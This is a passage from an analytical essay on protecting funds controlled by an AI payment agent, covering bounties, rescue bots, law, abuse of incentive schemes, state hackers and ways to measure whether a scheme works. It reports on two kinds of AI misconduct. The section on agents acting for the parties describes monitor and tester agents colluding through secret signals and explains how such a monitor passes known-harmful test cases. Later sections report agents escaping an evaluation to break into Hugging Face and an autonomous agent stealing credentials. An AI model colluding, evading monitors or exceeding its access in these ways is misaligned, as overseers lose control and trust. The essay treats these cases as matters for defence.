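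The bots also compete with one another. Shou and colleagues put $3,000 in a deliberately flawed contract and attacked it. At least six bots made 189 bids in under 600 milliseconds, raising the price they paid for processing from 10 units to 60,000. The winner's fee consumed about 80% of the money. If the same happened to $10 million, $2 million would be left, and the owner would get $1.8 million after a 10% reward. A black hat's bot can afford to bid almost the whole amount, so a white hat's bot must match it or lose. The race still leaves the original thief with nothing, which deters theft even when the owner recovers very little.

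Shou and colleagues therefore built a system that acts before or after an attack. In 50 of 54 attacks, the attackers placed their exploit program on the blockchain at least a second before running it. The system copies the program, works out any missing settings and moves the money to safety before the attack. After an attack, it looks for money the thief left behind and for other contracts with the same flaw. In one case, the first thief took only $2,000 and later ones took more than $692,000. The system rescued $11.2 million in 28 incidents over about two months.

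That is a good result for a rescue tool, but a thief could use the same software, and AI agents have since become much better at adapting exploits. The agreement covers only some of these bots. It defines a "generalized arbitrage bot" as software that watches waiting transactions and tries to get ahead of them for profit. The owner of such a bot may not have known that it was taking part in an attack, so the agreement doesn't require good intentions at that moment. The owner must return the money promptly after discovering it, and in any case within 72 hours. Security Alliance now gives all rescuers a 72-hour limit. The 2023 text also seems to exclude these owners from its definition of an eligible white hat, so their right to the 10% is uncertain.

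Bots that copy an attacker's transaction would be of little use to the company with the payment agent. They work on a flawed smart contract because anyone can call it. The agent's wallet, however, signs each payment to a particular recipient, and a bot can't redirect it. A rescuer would have to fool the agent with another forged invoice. It would be safer to let approved outsiders place a temporary hold on payments and reward them when the hold stops a real theft.

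### What the law protects

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has no general exemption for good-faith research. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under it for such research, which it defined as testing, investigating or correcting a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy does not protect people who look for flaws in order to extort the owner, bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits. A rescuer would be unwise to rely on the policy, because moving $10 million of somebody else's money goes far beyond testing.

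In the European Union, a 2013 directive requires countries to punish serious cases of deliberate access to a computer system "without right". The owner's permission therefore protects a tester, but whether a tester without permission is protected depends on national law. The 2022 NIS2 directive requires each country to appoint a coordinator for reports of flaws but leaves researchers' liability to national governments. Belgium began protecting researchers in 2023 and Portugal in 2025, both under strict conditions. Portugal's law excludes anyone who seeks a financial benefit beyond normal professional pay, which might rule out a rescuer hoping for a 10% reward.

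Testing AI models fits these rules poorly. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot through an ordinary account may not have broken into anything, but may have violated the company's terms of use and can lose the account. A separate law prohibits bypassing digital locks, and in 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from it for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI. The office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came largely from other sources, such as terms of use.

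A written promise from the owner is therefore the most dependable protection, but it binds only the owner. GitHub warns researchers that its safe harbour can't bind any third party. The payment agent may run on one company's model, use another's wallet and send money through a bank. The owner's permission wouldn't stop the model's developer from banning a tester, so the owner should get the other firms' consent or provide a test copy that doesn't touch their live systems.

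Neither the Justice Department's policy nor the 2013 directive mentions autonomous agents. The Safe Harbor Agreement requires an eligible white hat to be a person who has read and accepted the terms. Its definition of a bot excludes AI agents that detect attacks by any means other than watching pending transactions. The person or company running an agent would probably be held responsible for what it did, including any rescue they didn't order. An owner that wants help from such agents should require each operator to register beforehand and accept responsibility, and should let the agents raise an alarm or request a hold but not move the money.

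## Checking the scheme for abuse and for attackers it cannot deter

A bounty, a rescue reward, an insurance payout or a power to freeze can pay somebody for causing harm as well as for preventing it. Before launching the scheme, the company with the payment agent can check for this by listing everyone who can earn money from the scheme or hold up a payment, and asking what each would do if they cared only about money. It then compares the gain from the worst action with the gain from honest behaviour. If the harmful action pays better, the company changes the rule and repeats the check, because fixing one abuse can create another.

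| Party | What the scheme lets them do | Abuse that could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Employee or contractor | Change the agent's code and rules | Plant a flaw and share the bounty |
| Finder | Choose when to report a flaw | Keep it secret until the bounty rises |
| Owner | Decide which reports are valid | Deny or downgrade a good report |
| Policyholder or customer | Claim for a theft | Stage the theft |
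| Supplier | Raise an alarm about a payment | Have a rival's money frozen |
| Key holder | Freeze funds | Freeze them for private gain, or take a bribe to do nothing |

The company should then check the parties in pairs, since two parties can share a gain that neither could get alone. Six parties make 15 pairs, which take an afternoon to check. The worst pairs combine a party that can create a problem with one that earns money when the problem is discovered.

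### Insiders who plant flaws

An employee could add a flaw to the payment agent and tell a friend where to find it. Suppose the friend has a 90% chance of collecting the $1 million bounty, unless the company exposes the plan, which would cost the two of them $3 million in lost pay, legal fees and prison time. If s is the chance of exposure, the plan pays if

(1 − s) × $0.9 million > s × $3 million

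The company therefore has to expose about 23% of such plans to make them unprofitable. If a daily limit on payments lets it cut the bounty to $100,000, exposing 3% is enough. An insider with this much access could also steal from the fund, but would have to launder the stolen money, which isn't necessary with a bounty.

There seems to be no documented case of an insider planting a flaw to collect a bounty. The nearest case is probably that of a HackerOne employee who read researchers' confidential reports in 2022 and submitted the same flaws to customers under another name. Insiders have planted flaws for other reasons. In 2024, a developer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many versions of Linux. A trusted volunteer had hidden it there after more than two years of useful work on the tool. An insider may also be an attacker from the first day. *North Korea stole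 a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025) describes how North Korea has placed its own workers in crypto companies as IT staff.

The best remedy is to trace every flaw that earns a large bounty to the change that introduced it, and to find out who wrote and approved that change. The company can hold back half of the bounty during the investigation. It should still pay an honest researcher who finds a flaw that an insider planted, or researchers will worry that it might blame an insider to avoid paying. If the company also plants harmless flaws of its own, as Gersbach and colleagues suggest, it can use the sealed record of those changes to tell them apart from anything an employee added in secret.

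### Finders who wait for a higher bounty

A finder who expects the bounty to rise can gain by waiting, but somebody else may report the flaw first. If h is the chance of that happening, waiting pays if

(1 − h) × future bounty > current bounty

In the RAND data that Oyama and colleagues cite, h is below 1% over 90 days. At 1%, a finder should wait 90 days for any increase of more than about 1%. AI has probably raised h, because many people now search the same code with the same models. If h were 30%, only an increase of more than 43% would justify waiting. Nobody seems to have measured how many finders wait, and those who do have no reason to admit it.

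A bounty set at 10% of the funds at risk can reward waiting to report a flaw, even if the owner never changes the rule. If deposits in a smart contract grow from $10 million to $20 million, the bounty doubles, and so does the amount a thief could take in the meantime.

The best remedy is a promise like OpenAI's to top up recent bounties after an increase. It would last 12 months instead of 30 days and cover increases caused by growth in the fund. Finders could then report at once without losing anything. Raising bounties on the same date every year would be a mistake, because finders would learn to hold reports back as the date approached.

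### Owners who deny valid reports

An owner who wrongly rejects a report can fix the flaw quietly and keep the bounty. Denying a valid $1 million claim saves the company $1 million. When the recovery share, r, is 75%, a successful theft of the $10 million fund costs the company $2.5 million. Denial therefore pays unless it drives researchers away or turns them into attackers, leading to an average of at least 0.4 more successful thefts. Reputation may not be enough to keep an owner honest, especially one that expects only one or two major reports.

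Rejecting a report can backfire quickly. In 2019, the games company Valve rejected a report about a flaw in its Steam software as outside the rules of its bug bounty programme. The researcher published the flaw, Valve banned him, and he published another. Valve later admitted that turning him away was a mistake. The rejection seems to have come from a bad rule rather than a dishonest owner, but researchers can rarely tell which is to blame.

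The company can deposit the bounty with a third party and let an arbitrator decide disputes. Suppose researchers appeal against 60% of wrongful rejections, and the arbitrator rules correctly in 90% of these appeals. The company then pays only 54% of the claims it wrongly denies, so cheating still saves money. A penalty of about 85% of the bounty for each appeal it loses would remove the gain. The penalty should go to an arbitration fund rather than to the researcher, who might otherwise appeal against fair rejections to win it.

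Downgrading a report is harder to prove, because the owner admits the flaw and disputes only its severity. The rule used for the payment agent makes downgrading more difficult because it counts successful attacks in 100 runs and the money a thief could take in a day. The arbitrator can repeat the test on a sealed copy of the agent.

### Staged thefts

Suppose the company's managers secretly move the $10 million to their own accounts and claim on the company's insurance, and treat the company's money as their own. Freezes and reversals return r of it to the company. The rest shrinks in laundering to a share k, and the insurer covers a share i of what the company has lost. The managers' gain is

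(1 − r) × V × (k + i − 1) − L

With k at 0.7 and an expected penalty, L, of $0.5 million, the gain depends on the insurance as follows.

| Share of the loss insured | Gain if nothing is recoverable | Gain if r is 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$0.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| 50% | $1.5 million | $0 |
| 80% | $4.5 million | $0.75 million |
| 100% | $6.5 million | $1.25 million |

The managers could therefore profit from robbing the fund if more than about a third of it is insured, unless the company can recover much of the money. They may also know how to delay the freeze, so the 75% column is probably optimistic. An insurer can cover only half the loss and choose its own investigator. It should also require that someone outside the company can order a freeze.

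Insiders with no insurance policy can also gain if the owner refunds the victims. In December 2025, attackers took about $7 million from users of Trust Wallet, which makes software for holding cryptocurrency. According to Asianet Newsable's *Binance’s CZ Says Trust Wallet Will Refund $7M After Security Hack*, Changpeng Zhao, the founder of Binance, promised refunds and suggested an insider might have been involved. Trust Wallet then received nearly two claims for every affected wallet it had found, so some claims were probably duplicates or frauds. An owner who promises refunds should make each claimant prove they controlled the wallet before the theft, and check whether the stolen money went to one of the claimant's other accounts.

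### False alarms that freeze a rival

A supplier might report a competitor's invoices as forged so that the company stops paying the competitor. Suppose a false alarm has a 30% chance of causing a two-day payment freeze, and the freeze would make the competitor miss an order, which would bring the accuser $100,000 in profit. The false alarm is then worth $30,000 to the accuser on average. If the company recognises 80% of malicious alarms and keeps the accuser's deposit in those cases, the deposit has to exceed $37,500 to make a false alarm unprofitable, which is more than most honest suppliers would risk to report a suspicion.

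Shortening the freeze works better. If the rival has a 1% chance of losing the order during a two-hour hold, a false alarm is worth $300, and a deposit of $375 is enough. The company can extend the hold if it finds evidence of fraud, and compensate the rival if it doesn't.

Copyright law has produced similar abuse. In 2019, YouTube sued a man it accused of filing false copyright claims against video makers to extort money from them. The claims were easy to file and could threaten a victim's whole channel.

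Institutions that worry about false alarms may act too slowly on real ones. After a theft from the South Korean exchange Upbit in November 2025, police asked Binance to freeze about 470 million won in stolen tokens. CryptoPotato's *Binance Criticized Over Limited Response to Upbit Hack* cites a report that Binance froze about 17% of that amount and took about 15 hours to do so because it wanted to check the facts. Binance disputes that its response was late or partial. An immediate hold that expires after a few hours would have given it time to check without letting the tokens be moved.

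### Key holders who abuse or lose control of a freeze

Elem and Talmon point out that every emergency power gives somebody a new way to attack or abuse the system. Their examples include World Liberty Financial, a crypto venture linked to the Trump family, which in 2025 blocked $107 million worth of tokens belonging to Justin Sun, one of its investors. World Liberty acted as both accuser and judge, and Sun denied wrongdoing.

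Requiring more signatures for a freeze makes it harder to abuse but easier to block. If a freeze needs m of n key holders to sign, m corrupt or hacked holders can abuse it, and n − m + 1 can block it. The table assumes three holders, each with an independent 5% chance of being corrupt or hacked in a given year.

| Signatures needed | Chance that somebody can abuse the freeze | Chance that somebody can block it |
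|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14% |

A thief has good reason to bribe people to stay silent, because with an hourly limit of $1 million, each extra hour lets the thief take another $1 million and keep $0.7 million after laundering. Bribing one person would be enough if all three had to sign, but the thief would have to bribe all three if any of them could act alone.

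The company can get most of both benefits by letting any one holder start a freeze of a few hours and requiring two holders to extend it or release suspicious payments. Someone who abuses the power to start a freeze then does little damage. The 5% chances also have to be independent, so the holders should use different devices and keep their keys in different places.

Temporary powers can become permanent through renewal. Elem and Talmon compare this to Israel's state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948, partly because other laws depend on it. The company should therefore set a fixed limit on how many times anyone can extend a freeze. Key holders should also promise not to trade any asset whose price a freeze could affect.

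### When AI agents act for the parties

AI makes it easier to deny planting a flaw. If a coding agent wrote the faulty line, an employee who had asked for it in vague terms can blame the agent. The company should therefore keep the instructions given to its coding agents as well as the code they produce. AI also makes false alarms easier to write, as it has with bounty reports. It probably changes staged thefts less, because they depend on access and on somebody paying the claim.

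A tester's agent and the company's monitoring agent might cooperate, which is a new danger. The tester's agent could mark a forged invoice with an odd phrase, and the monitor could approve any invoice containing it. The operators might have arranged the signal, or two copies of the same model might choose the same one without any contact.

Järviniemi (2025) tested the second possibility in *Subversion via Focal Points*. Two isolated copies of a model had to devise instructions for a program writer and a monitor. The instructions had to let one harmful program through while still catching those in a set of test cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually failed because the copies chose different signals, but sometimes they agreed on one that wasn't obvious. Järviniemi had asked the models to collude, so the experiment measures their ability to do so and provides little evidence of how often agents would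 try. Newer models may coordinate better.

The experiment also reveals a weakness in a common defence. *AI Control* (Greenblatt et al., 2023) checked a possibly dishonest monitor by including known harmful programs among those it examined. A monitor that approves everything will fail this check, but one that approves harmful programs only when they carry a secret mark will catch every unmarked test case and appear honest. The company can make this trick harder by turning the tester's own past submissions into test cases, rewording messages before the monitor reads them, and using models from different developers. A fixed limit on payments still works if all these measures fail.

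Agents can also cooperate without an experimenter asking them to. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. An owner therefore can't rely on separate machines to keep agents independent.

Manipulated payment agents have so far caused very little of the recorded loss. Unchained (2026) reports that the security company Blockaid counted one such theft in the first half of 2026, a $216,000 loss at Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot. That was about 0.02% of the $1.1 billion stolen. The share will probably rise as agents control more money.

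### The theft from Binance

Some attackers would continue even if the company prevented every abuse of its scheme. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies responsibility.

AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) summarises Binance's account. In June, an employee on its wallet development team downloaded a tool that hackers had altered. Binance discovered this and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team. In September, another engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through a fake recruitment process, including a video meeting with the head of an invented company, and then downloaded malicious code. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers'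 machines. Nine days later, they launched the theft from one developer's computer using the other's credentials.

The hackers emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes. Binance suspended withdrawals, but this didn't stop every unauthorised transfer, and staff had to invent a procedure for cancelling the hackers' permissions. The last transfer came almost four hours after the first. If the wallets had been limited to releasing $100 million an hour, the loss would have been about $400 million, provided the two developers' computers couldn't change the limit.

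Freezes and seizures had put about 46% of the stolen money out of the hackers' reach by 23 November, according to figures in the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), but most of it had not gone back to Binance. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) describes the return of $28 million in early December as the first major recovery. That was less than 0.5% of what the hackers took. Binance repaid customers from its own reserves.

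### Why a state is hard to deter

A recovery share of 46% would not discourage such a group, because its members work for a government that won't arrest them. If laundering leaves them with 70% of the unrecovered $3.4 billion, they gain about $2.4 billion. Binance said it had blocked 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If the theft was one success in 58 similar attempts, the average attempt brought in about $41 million. Binance would have had to save almost 99% of the money to reduce that average to $1 million. The 57 threats were surely not all attempts on this scale, but the calculation shows that one success can cover the cost of many failures.

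A state can also wait years to launder stolen money because it has no police to fear at home, but this group apparently chooses not to. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes researcher Michael Barnhart, who says the group quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that the funds will be frozen. The tracing company Elliptic found them moving funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds, which makes a fixed list of blocked addresses nearly useless.

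Freezing stolen funds after the thieves have handed them to launderers can still make the next theft less profitable. If launderers want to keep 30% of whatever survives and expect to lose half to freezes, they will pay the thieves at most 35 cents for each stolen dollar instead of 70. The state still has a reason to attack, so against attackers like these, owners have to rely mainly on limiting what one intrusion can reach.

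### Stolen keys and deceived staff

A bounty for flaws in Binance's code would not have prevented the theft, because the hackers entered through its employees. Many of the largest thefts are similar. The $1.46 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025 began with the laptop of a software developer at a supplier, according to Fortune (2026). The attackers who robbed Drift spent six months on the operation and met Drift's contributors in person, Unchained reports.

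TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) counted 207 thefts in the first half of 2026, totalling $972 million. Attacks on keys, credentials and the systems that authorise payments made up about 15% of the thefts but 76% of the losses. Blockaid's figure is similar, at 74%. Two thefts, from Drift and KelpDAO, account for $577 million of TRM Labs' total, and without them these attacks' share of the losses drops to about 41%. The category also covers more than deceived staff, since the KelpDAO thieves fed false data to a verification service.

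Code bounties therefore address most of the thefts, since smart contract flaws caused 125 of the 207, but perhaps only a quarter to a half of the money stolen. A small project is unlikely to attract a six-month operation by a foreign state, so fixing its code may still be the better investment.

The company can extend its scheme to people and procedures. It could hire testers to send staff fake job offers and altered tools, with clear limits on what the testers may do. It could also pay employees a few hundred dollars for reporting a suspicious recruiter. These reports should go to an outside service that keeps names confidential, because employees looking for another job, as the Binance engineer was, have an obvious reason not to tell their employer about an interview.

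### Attackers who are not looking for money

A saboteur can succeed without keeping any of the stolen funds. Unlock Blockchain's *Security & Audits* lists the June 2025 attack by Predatory Sparrow, a pro-Israel group, on Nobitex, Iran's largest crypto exchange. The group destroyed about $90 million by sending it to addresses for which nobody is thought to hold the keys. Laundering costs and negotiated fees don't deter an attacker like this. A fund-wide freeze might even suit them, since it stops the company from paying anyone. The company's narrower holds give a saboteur less to gain from setting off an alarm.

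The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't after money either. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. A higher bounty would not have influenced them, and a fine could affect only the company that ran them. That company needed to restrict what the agents could reach and be ready to shut them down.

Other agents look for resources that they or their operators can use. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an agent that spent two weeks trying to steal credentials for cloud services and advanced AI models. It used more than 40 disposable accounts, so limits on each account did little to slow it. Perplexity, an AI company, blocked it partly with a fixed rule that checked the destination of each connection as it was made. The owner of a payment agent would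 overlook this kind of attacker by counting only the $10 million within reach, because the payment agent's access to computing power and AI models is also worth stealing.

### Why a quiet year proves little

A few very large thefts account for much of the losses, which makes it hard to tell whether a scheme works. Elem and Talmon found that loss sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution with an exponent of about 1.33. In the usual form of this distribution, a theft ten times as large is only about 21 times as rare, and the largest 1% of thefts account for roughly a third of all losses. The average theft in TRM Labs' data cost $4.7 million, while the median cost about $219,000.

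One theft can therefore reverse a trend. *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (The Block, 2026) reports that losses in the first half of 2026 were less than half those of a year earlier, and that the bounty platform Immunefi partly credited bounties for a longer decline. But CertiK, a security company, calculated that losses rose by about 28% excluding the Bybit theft, and TRM Labs warned that attackers had not become less capable. In October, the Binance hackers took more than six times as much in one night as all thieves had taken in the first half of 2026.

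The company faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose its yearly chance of a major theft is 10% without the scheme and 5% if the scheme works. A year without a major theft is likely either way, so someone who started out 50% confident that the scheme works should be only 51% confident after one such year and 63% after ten. It would take 59 such years in a row to establish with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is no more than 5%.

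### Measures that inform sooner

The company can measure the time from a release to the first valid report within weeks, but a long wait may mean either that the agent has few flaws or that nobody is looking. The company can find out which by planting a harmless flaw. If nobody finds it in three months, the programme isn't attracting enough serious searchers.

The share of serious flaws that white hats find first is closer to what the company wants to know. Immunefi recorded 837 valid reports on its platform in the first half of 2026, against 207 thefts across the industry. Many of the reports concerned minor flaws, and some of the thefts involved no flaw in code, so these figures don't show that white hats found 80% of serious flaws first. The company should count only serious flaws in its own system. Even then, if white hats found 14 of 20 flaws first, the 95% confidence interval would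 be about 46% to 88%, so the company may need several years of records to detect a modest improvement.

It can also estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams search independently, one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 10 are probably about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about four. If both teams use the same AI model, they will tend to find and miss the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low. The teams should therefore use different models and methods.

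Drills are the quickest way to test containment. Once a month, somebody can start a fake theft on a test copy without warning the staff and record how long they take to stop it, counting from the first payment rather than the first alarm. If 11 drills take 20 minutes each and one on a Saturday night takes six hours, the average is 48 minutes. With the $1 million hourly limit, that average implies a loss of $0.8 million, but a thief who knows when to strike could take $6 million, so the company should judge itself by the slowest drill.
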